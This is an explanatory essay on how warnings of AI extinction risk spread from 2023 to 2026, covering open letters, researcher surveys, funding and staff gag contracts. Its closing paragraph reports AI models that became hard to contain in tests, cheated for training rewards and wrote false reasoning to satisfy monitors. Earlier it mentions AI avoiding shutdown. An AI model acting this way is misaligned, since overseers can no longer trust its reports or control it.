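Public support for nuclear power has not recovered steadily since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In Gallup's polls, which have asked since 1994 whether people favour using nuclear energy, support peaked at 62% in 2010, the year before Fukushima. It had fallen to 55% by 2023 and was back at 61% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*. Any effect Three Mile Island had on opinion had therefore largely worn off within about 30 years, at least on this general question. The polls cannot show how much sooner it might have worn off without Chernobyl.

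Support for nuclear power seems to depend heavily on concern about energy. The polling firm Bisconti (2026) noted that support has historically been highest when that concern is greatest. Its respondents also felt less well informed about nuclear power than a year earlier but were more favourable to it, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people fear it because they don't understand it. Pew found that support has risen since 2020 by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Supporters of both parties may be reacting to the same conditions, such as growing demand for power, although politicians in both parties have also promoted nuclear energy.

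Demand for electricity is growing partly because of AI. Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) described an attempt to reopen three closed plants, with as much as $4.4 billion in federal loans. No commercial reactor is known to have returned to service after its owner began decommissioning it. All three plants had closed early largely because their electricity was too expensive. Microsoft has now signed a 20-year contract with one and Google a 25-year contract with another, and both companies will pay extra for power for their data centres, according to Dalrymple.

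Microsoft's power will come from Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 and is now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. Its owner expects to restart it in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The Palisades plant in Michigan is further ahead. Workers have loaded its fuel and put the reactor's head back on, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), but it was not yet producing power at the end of November. Italy's Senate approved a return to nuclear power in September 2026, although Italian voters had rejected it in referendums after Chernobyl and Fukushima.

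Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that the owners restarting the reactors were not setting a high enough safety standard, and The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026) reported continuing unease in Pennsylvania. But stigma seems never to have been decisive for Unit 1, which ran beside the wrecked reactor for 34 years, closed when it could not make money, and will reopen because a customer will pay enough for its electricity.

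### How far the comparison with AI holds

Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, argued that events have the widest ripple effects when people dread or poorly understand them, and that distrust of those managing the risk makes the effects worse. Extinction from AI has all of these features. It would be the ultimate catastrophe, even specialists disagree about how it might happen, and the companies that warn of it are also building AI. Insiders in both industries have signaled danger by leaving in protest, from the General Electric engineers in the 1970s to Jacob Coxon at Anthropic in 2026.

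In the same March 2026 poll, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 18 points more than opposed a nuclear plant (Fortune, 2026). But this opposition may not reflect fear of extinction, since people can object to a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills.

There is more direct evidence about the risk of nuclear accidents than about the risk of extinction from AI. The world's commercial reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have each destroyed much of at least one reactor's core. That is about one accident per 6,700 years of operation. Three events leave a wide range of uncertainty, from about one per 2,300 years to one per 32,000, but it is narrow enough to rule out some claims about reactor safety. Engineers can also study each step from a stuck valve to a melted core and estimate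 how often it happens.

AI extinction has no such record. Lesser failures, such as a system ignoring its instructions, can be counted, but nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction from their frequency. People can also repair the faults revealed by an accident like Three Mile Island, but they could not do so after extinction. If AI had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island, specialists would probably disagree about whether it was a warning or proof that the safeguards worked.

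The economic conditions are different too. When the public became alarmed about nuclear power, the industry already had too many plants on order, expensive loans and falling demand for new capacity. The AI industry wants so much electricity that it is paying to reopen old reactors. If weak demand caused much of nuclear power's slowdown in the 1970s, a similar level of public alarm would probably slow AI less than it slowed nuclear power, unless it led governments to impose limits.

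## Who raised the alarm about AI in 2023, and through which channels

Some of the people who warned about AI in 2023 were still running the companies that built it, unlike the engineers who left General Electric to oppose nuclear power. A few small non-profit groups drafted the warnings and collected the signatures. Journalists then reported the warnings to the public, often in stronger terms.

### The pause letter

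About two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped set up the non-profit (Fortune, 2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories did not. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of the largest computing clusters, and liability for harm caused by AI.

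The letter does not contain the word "extinction". Its signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". People worried about unemployment and people worried about human extinction could therefore both sign it.

FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, the heads of several campaign groups, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. Somebody shared it on social media too early, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The list eventually grew to 31,810 names. No executives from the biggest AI companies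 supported the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023). Elon Musk did sign, and reporters soon learned that he was backing a rival to ChatGPT.

### A magazine article and a resignation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent 20 years trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously, refused to sign FLI's letter because he thought it asked for too little. He explained why in Time magazine on 29 March, writing that he expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions. His article included details that were easier to picture than anything in FLI's letter. He sketched how the deaths might happen, with an AI emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and quoted an email from his partner about a child losing her first tooth,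 whom they did not expect to grow up.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He thought governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some people took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later he added that he had meant accepting the risk that another country might retaliate, and that he still opposed the first use of nuclear weapons.

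People who shared Yudkowsky's concerns disagreed about whether his article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, would help. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that studies how money and effort can do the most good. On the movement's online forum, one commenter expected the article to alienate potential allies. Another had shared it with four friends outside the movement, one of whom wanted to slow AI down drastically while another found the article overwrought. A third doubted that there would ever be a unified strategy for talking to the public. These are only forum comments, but they don't seem to come from people running a single campaign.

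Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. He had not signed FLI's letter, or the one that 19 current and former leaders of an academic AI society released a few days after it. In *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023), he said he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He also said on Twitter that Google had "acted very responsibly", according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers*.

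In 2021 Hinton had told an audience in Mumbai that robots taking over was "a very long way off" and that autonomous weapons frightened him much more. He said he changed his mind when Google and OpenAI built systems using far more data, and he began to suspect that in some ways they worked better than the brain. His resignation showed the public that a respected scientist was worried about AI, though much of what he told Metz concerned nearer dangers than extinction, including misinformation, lost jobs and people who would use AI for bad purposes.

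### Why the extinction statement had 22 words

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published its statement on 30 May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement gives no probability, date, cause or remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) that it was meant to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and how to address them. He thought a menu of 30 possible policies would have diluted the message.

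CAIS also chose the word "extinction" carefully. Hendrycks told Heaven that "existential risk" would have been like a Rorschach test, with people reading different things into it. He wanted to make clear that the statement was not about an economic crash, although many signatories were also concerned about other risks.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders at Meta did not sign. CAIS staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which prevented the false signatures that had embarrassed FLI.

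The earlier public letter made a long list of demands and did not use the word "extinction". The later one, published two months afterwards, used the word but made no demands. The change probably made it much easier for company heads to sign.

### From a priority to a crisis

The CAIS statement is about what governments and others should prioritize. A person could agree with it while thinking extinction very unlikely, since a small chance of losing everyone may deserve more effort than it gets. CAIS blurred this on the day of publication by heading its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds more like a comparison of the risks' size than of their priority.

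Journalists made the warning stronger than the original. Fortune's headline for Bove (2023) described the risk as "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare". Bova (2023) reported Hendrycks's list of several separate dangers under the headline *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*. For Australia's ABC, Vincent wrote in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority* that the biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". Popular Science's writers doubted the warning in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, but still told readers that the signatories had proclaimed an "extinction crisis".

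*Time* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover of 12 June. Techdirt's *2023*, a critical history of that year's coverage, traced the competition for headlines to an earlier story, Roose's account of his unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who later signed the extinction statement, said that one would normally just fix such a bug and apologise, but that this one had become one of the most-read stories in *New York Times* history.

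As the warning became more dramatic, it no longer included the harm AI was already doing. FLI had at least mentioned jobs and propaganda. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, objected that official talk of "safety" had come to leave out people who lost state benefits because of faulty systems and refugees turned away because of mistranslated testimony. But she described extinction as a worry about a time hundreds of years away, which misrepresents people like Hinton, who no longer thought smarter-than-human AI was even 30 years off.

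### Who did what

Kasperson and colleagues would call all these people and organisations amplification stations. Sorting them by role shows what each group contributed.

| Role | Examples | What they did to the message |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Gave it authority; Hinton also added a story about a change of mind |
| Campaign groups | FLI, CAIS | Chose the words and gathered the names; CAIS removed the demands |
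| Company heads | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Added an admission about their own products, without a promise to stop |
| Funders | Open Philanthropy, Musk | Paid for organisers and policy staff |
| Journalists | Metz, Roose, the editors of Time | Spread it widely, often dropping the qualifications |
| Officials | Ted Lieu, Ursula von der Leyen | Repeated or endorsed it in public office |

Several people belong in more than one row. Musk signed FLI's letter, supported FLI and competed with OpenAI. Ted Lieu, a US congressman, signed the CAIS statement. Hassabis is a scientist who runs a company, and in 2023 he briefed Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on whether AI was an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Hassabis and Amodei as "AI Scientists" and Altman among the "Other Notable Figures".

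European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the CAIS wording almost exactly in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

### Were they availability entrepreneurs?

Kuran and Sunstein's label fits CAIS well. Above the statement, CAIS explained that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of AI. It wanted to remove that obstacle and create "common knowledge" of how many experts had such concerns, so that each would know that the others knew. This is close to a plan for ending the silence that Kuran and Sunstein describe. Anyone afraid of looking like a crank could sign alongside Hinton and hundreds of others. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people consider respectable.

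CAIS fits the "availability" half of the label less well. Lois Gibbs took a child's coffin to the state capitol, and television viewers saw NRDC's finding presented with a picture of a poisoned apple. Extinction from AI has no victims to show, and the CAIS statement describes none. Its comparison with pandemics may have made the risk easier to picture, since Covid had recently killed millions. Hendrycks himself drew the parallel with Covid, observing that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before it either.

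Yudkowsky used vivid images and clearly wanted to alarm people. But he also wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, so his article seems to have been partly an attempt to state his view honestly, whether or not it worked. Hinton is a weaker case because, although he gave interviews and told CNN he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", as Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported, he ran no organisation and wrote none of the letters.

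Since availability entrepreneurs can be sincere, and even right, the label is a poor tool for deciding whom to believe.

### Money and policy staff

On the day the CAIS statement appeared, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz complained that nobody could tell who was funding CAIS. The organisation did not immediately answer when the Los Angeles Times asked. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* identified Open Philanthropy as one funder. The foundation, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given CAIS $5.2 million late in 2022.

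Politico focused more on the foundation's links to government. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, and so did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also gave the think tank RAND more than $15 million in spring 2023 to study AI and biological risks.

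Critics told Politico that this was a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to companies that new rules would affect. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz promised to put any profits from Anthropic back into philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy spokesman said that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and that many of the foundation's grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe.

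Horizon's director said it did not choose fellows for their views on AI risk, send them to particular offices or pursue particular policies. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The document therefore does little to settle whether Horizon chose fellows for their views. Open Philanthropy described the first 15 fellows as working on either AI or biosecurity, and a spokesman for one of the three senators said his office's fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology.

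Other groups pay for fellows in Congress, and federal law allows it. Even supporters of the program told Politico that it existed because Congress employs too few people who understand technology.

None of this is evidence of an availability cascade, which depends on what people hear others say in public. Persuading officials directly is a different process, though it may be more effective than alarming the public. A fellow can help draft a bill even when no voter has heard of extinction risk. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, wrote in April 2023 that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff members, and asked recipients to keep the document off the public internet. He also testified publicly to a Senate panel in September about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

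### What company heads stood to gain

The people who warned about AI while selling it attracted suspicion at once. Critics alleged several motives:

- Fear is good advertising. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, told Heaven that companies benefit if people believe their work is powerful enough to be frightening.
- A distant danger is cheaper to discuss than present harm. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in the magazine Undark that correcting biased systems would cost companies far more than paying for workshops on extinction.
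- Rules against a future rogue AI could protect existing companies from competition. Altman supported government licences for the makers of the largest models, the kind of proposal that Lazar and colleagues distrusted.

Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincerely worried, but he argued that commercial pressures had also shaped the warning. He considered the danger remote because he saw no obvious path from programs that predict the next word to an AI that could escape human control. That view was common in 2023 but is harder to defend given the progress since.

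The replies were rather thin. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong", and that his company wanted to work with the government to prevent that. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private. Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered the charge that safety rules would favour big companies by saying that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on the companies building them and so help smaller ones. Many experts disputed this. When Politico asked about links to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI declined to comment and Anthropic would not comment on the record.

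The company heads signed a one-sentence statement that committed them to nothing, but did not sign a letter calling for a six-month pause in their work. They may have been using fear as advertising, or they may have been frightened but expected rivals to carry on regardless. FLI suspected that the companies would have liked a pause but were afraid of falling behind.

Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory. If Hendrycks was right about what executives had been saying in private, his account suggests real worry, since people don't usually keep an advertising message private. Meta also had strong commercial reasons to make AI seem powerful, yet its leaders did not sign, and its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, ridiculed the idea of extinction risk. The companies also disagreed about regulation. In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because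 it "looks like picking winners".

Mixed motives are perhaps the most likely explanation for the company heads' warnings, as they are for suicide hotlines that raise money on the false belief that suicides rise at Christmas. Such motives give outsiders a reason to discount these warnings somewhat, but not those of Hinton, who had just left his job at Google.

### A warning from the builders

At Love Canal and in the Alar scare, residents and campaigners accused an industry of poisoning people, and the industry denied it. In 2023, leaders of the AI industry raised the alarm themselves. This is unusual but has happened before. FLI pointed to the biologists who halted some of their own recombinant DNA experiments until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The AI companies, however, continued their work.

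Hinton was a more convincing source for an informational cascade than Alar campaigners such as Meryl Streep, because he plainly understood neural networks and few parents can have thought she understood the chemistry of apples. A warning from him also makes it safer to sound worried, since it is hard to dismiss a fear as ignorant when one of the field's founders shares it. *AI #14*, a newsletter whose writer welcomed the CAIS statement, noted that when a reporter raised extinction at the White House that week, "no one laughed" this time.

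Kasperson and colleagues' framework supports the same conclusion, because a resignation on grounds of conscience has high signal value. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* reported that insiders' worries were "attracting particular attention". Stephen Hawking and Musk made headlines when they warned about AI in the mid-2010s, but, as Heaven observed, they were not AI experts. AI systems were also much less impressive then, so the messengers alone cannot explain why the later warnings spread further.

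The warnings from AI companies could also damage trust in those companies. After Three Mile Island, people had to infer from an accident that the managers might not be in control. In 2023 the managers of AI companies told the public this themselves while continuing to build the technology. A listener might conclude that the danger was real, that the executives were reckless, or that they did not mean what they said. The public dispute between Hinton and LeCun may have added to the alarm, if Kasperson and colleagues were right about the effect of open disagreement among experts.

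People who build AI know how quickly it is improving, but this does not make them experts on extinction. Karina Vold, a philosopher who signed the statement, had acknowledged in 2017 that arguments about existential risk must be theoretical. Hinton reversed his view within two years, which suggests that expert judgment was unsettled.

The length of the list can also be misleading, because company employees signed only after the text had gone to Hinton and a few other eminent scientists. Some employees had probably been worried for years, but others may have signed because of the names already on it.

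## What AI researchers say in private and in public

Asking researchers anonymously is one way to learn whether their public warnings reflect what they think. If social pressure shapes their public statements, those statements should differ from their anonymous answers, and the difference should change as the pressure does.

### How the test works

The surge of warnings in 2023 has at least three possible explanations, which predict different results.

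| Explanation | Anonymous worry | Public worry |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers changed their minds | Rises | Rises |
| Researchers who were already worried felt freer to say so | Stays level | Rises towards the anonymous level |
| Researchers who were not worried felt pressed to sound worried | Stays level | Rises above the anonymous level |

If researchers report more worry in anonymous surveys, they may have responded to new evidence or copied one another, and the surveys cannot show which. Signatures are hard to compare with survey answers, because signing the 2023 statement did not commit anyone to a probability.

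### Three surveys, before and after the surge

The best anonymous evidence comes from three surveys, conducted in 2016, 2022 and 2023, of people who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, was involved in all three. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third, from October 2023, and compared it with the second, which took place a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

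In each survey, respondents imagined that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In 2022 and 2023, some respondents also directly estimated the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The wording of this second question varied, and each person saw only one version.

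| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the surveyors invited | Authors at two conferences | Half the authors at the same two | Authors at five conferences and in one journal |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | Median 5% | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 15.7% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
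| The same, from people's inability to control AI | Not asked | Median 10%, mean 20.5% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |

The typical researcher put the risk at about 5% before the surge, and still did five months after the extinction statement. Only 149 people answered the first version of the direct question in 2022, so the comparison is imprecise, but the mean is unlikely to have risen by more than about four percentage points. On the question with five outcomes, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

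Over the same 14 months, researchers did come to expect powerful AI much sooner. In 2022 their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023 the date was 2047. The surveys could therefore detect a change of view. Support for more safety research had also grown, but nearly all of that growth came before 2022.

The events of 2023 seem to have changed how easily most researchers could voice concern, or how many people listened, more than how concerned they were. Hinton is an exception because he did change his mind, and a few eminent converts could transform the public debate without shifting the median survey response.

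### How far to trust the 5%

The answers were inconsistent and depended on the wording. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general, but the median for the narrower question was twice as high. This may be because the narrower question gave respondents some idea of how extinction would happen, and people find an event more probable when they can picture how it would happen, as Tversky and Kahneman suggested.

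Ordinary people's estimates can shift far more than that. Grace and colleagues cited an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the experimenters asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other rare events. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The 5% is therefore poor evidence about the actual risk, but it is better evidence about whether opinion moved, because the surveyors used the same wording both times.

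The people who answered may not have been representative. About 85% of those invited in 2023 did not reply. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of respondents and nonrespondents, and found that people who worked in industry were only 61% as likely as average to respond, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. The survey is therefore least informative about company researchers, who may face the strongest pressure from employers. But only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people preoccupied with the subject did not dominate. The invitations mentioned only the future of AI progress and offered $50, partly to attract people with no strong views.

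*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) describes a poll of people who came to a talk on the subject. Their median estimate of the risk before the talk was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The main reason is probably that worried people are more likely to attend a talk about extinction, but the pollsters had also added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI development to the question, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

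A constant bias of this kind would not explain why the researchers' answers stayed level between 2022 and 2023. The second survey would have missed a real rise in worry only if it had attracted calmer people than the first. The publicity may have discouraged some worried researchers from responding or drawn in annoyed sceptics, but nothing in the comparison of respondents and non-respondents suggests that it did.

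### Anonymous answers beside signed ones

In the 2023 survey, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If they were typical of the roughly 18,500 researchers who received the invitation, more than 7,000 people in the field held that view. The extinction statement had about 350 signatories when CAIS published it, many of them executives or academics from other fields. Most of the 7,000 presumably never had the chance to sign, so the difference between the two numbers does not show how many were afraid to speak out. The comparison does show that the signatories did not need to exaggerate to sound as worried as a large minority of their colleagues.

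About 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and about 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Someone can believe that the public misunderstands AI and still think there is a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe. But if researchers had felt strong pressure to sound alarmed, they would probably have expressed more alarm in public than they did in 2023.

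The figures that well-known people give in public are mostly higher than the anonymous median and close to the anonymous mean. Scribner listed about 20% from Musk, 10% to 20% from Hinton, and 10% to 25% from Amodei, whose estimate covers catastrophes short of extinction. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was at one extreme, with 99.99%, and LeCun was at the other, judging an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Reporters seek out people with striking numbers, so such a list tends to exaggerate how much the field disagrees.

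Hinton's public estimate is lower than his own judgment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%. He has said that 50% is closer to his independent impression, and that he quotes 10% to 20% to allow for the opinions of people he respects who are less worried. Because he has been open about this, it isn't knowledge falsification. Adjusting for other people's opinions is sensible in an informational cascade, but it means that his public number partly repeats their views.

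### Surveys since 2023

Later surveys used different questions and different samples, so none of them extends the series directly.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning. P(doom) is insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading conference, and about 10% replied. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. A public debate between "doomers" and "accelerationists", the name-calling that Field complained of, poorly represents these people, who are neither alarmed nor dismissive.

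Field mainly wanted to find out how much the respondents knew about AI safety. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. It is central to many arguments for extinction risk, yet 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and only 21% knew it fairly well. Respondents who knew more about safety ideas were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field also asked about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Of those less familiar with it, 41% thought that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

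Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The causation could also be reversed, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Knowing about instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, were both the most worried and the best informed, and they may account for much of the link between knowledge and worry.

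His experiment bears more directly on availability. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages, including a vivid account of imminent superintelligence by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and no passage clearly had more effect than another. This suggests that one dramatic text does not easily frighten specialists, though with only 87 respondents left at that stage, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

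Academic experts also seem calmer than the public about AI in general. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate scenarios that ranged from new jobs to an AI that sees humans as a threat. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits.

In the same paper, Brauner and colleagues wrote that a third of the experts in an earlier survey expected superintelligence to be bad or extremely bad. Müller and Bostrom, who ran that survey around 2013, also anonymously, had reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) that the experts put the chance of such an outcome at about one in three. Presenting a probability that many experts shared as the view of a pessimistic third makes the field look more divided than it was.

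Opinion may have moved further by 2026. Scribner reported that 272 experts consulted by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% if companies carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm is a much lower bar than extinction, but the estimate covers only five years. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ too much to measure the change, but a rise of that size would fit with researchers changing their minds as AI improved.

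### What researchers say about the pressure on them

Before 2023, a researcher who worried about extinction risked ridicule. In 2015 the machine-learning scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and people in the field repeated the joke for years.

Out of concern for Google, Hinton held back from speaking publicly about the dangers of AI until he resigned from the company. He was 75 and famous by then, and could leave without much risk.

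In an August 2023 blog post, Yoshua Bengio wrote that AI researchers find it painful to think they may have contributed to something very destructive, and that it is natural to brush the thought aside. Anonymous surveys cannot detect this, because people who avoid thinking about a danger will give a low estimate in private too. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median estimate of the risk was 9% among people who had thought a lot about it and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

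There is much less testimony that researchers came to be penalized for voicing doubts about extinction risk. LeCun was still playing down the risk in 2026, as the founder of his own company. But he has a Turing Award, and a junior employee at a company whose leaders often talk about catastrophe may find it harder to say that the danger is exaggerated. People who hide their doubts are unlikely to say so publicly, so the scarcity of testimony is only weak evidence that few people hide them.

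### Contracts that kept staff quiet

Employees who wanted to raise the alarm about their own companies could lose money as well as their reputations. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, having left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle superhuman AI responsibly.

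Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and the company had never carried it out. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks of AI ranged from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, and that confidentiality agreements stopped the people who knew most from telling the public. They asked the companies to end agreements that forbid criticism over safety, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who go public if other channels fail.

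Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Outsiders are unlikely to see a more direct sign of reputational or financial pressure. It is harder to establish whether anyone lost a job because of that pressure. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had dismissed him in 2024 partly because he had sent its board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

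Secrecy of this kind works against a scare by weakening the signal from the people closest to the hazard, which Kasperson and colleagues would call attenuation. But it also gives outsiders reason to suspect that things are worse than they look. When the terms became public, they probably did more damage to trust in OpenAI than the criticism they had suppressed would have done.

### Company staff in 2026

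Two years later, speaking openly seemed much easier. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that if AI automates AI research, it could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development deliberately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, signed by name. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". CAIS had stated the same aim in 2023.

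The comparison with 2024 makes the companies look slightly better than they should. The 2024 letter accused employers of silencing their staff, whereas the 2026 signatories asked the government for something that some of their own bosses supported, so employees took little risk in signing.

Individual estimates followed in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. This startled the public, though at least two in five of the researchers surveyed in 2023 had anonymously given a figure that high for a slightly broader outcome. Nanda had also signed the 2024 letter under his own name, so he was already willing to speak publicly before Coxon resigned.

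By November, the concerns that researchers still kept private were about particular models and bosses. Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. Some of her sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were. Her sources had seen the models become hard to contain in internal tests. They also described models that cheated to earn rewards in training or wrote false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

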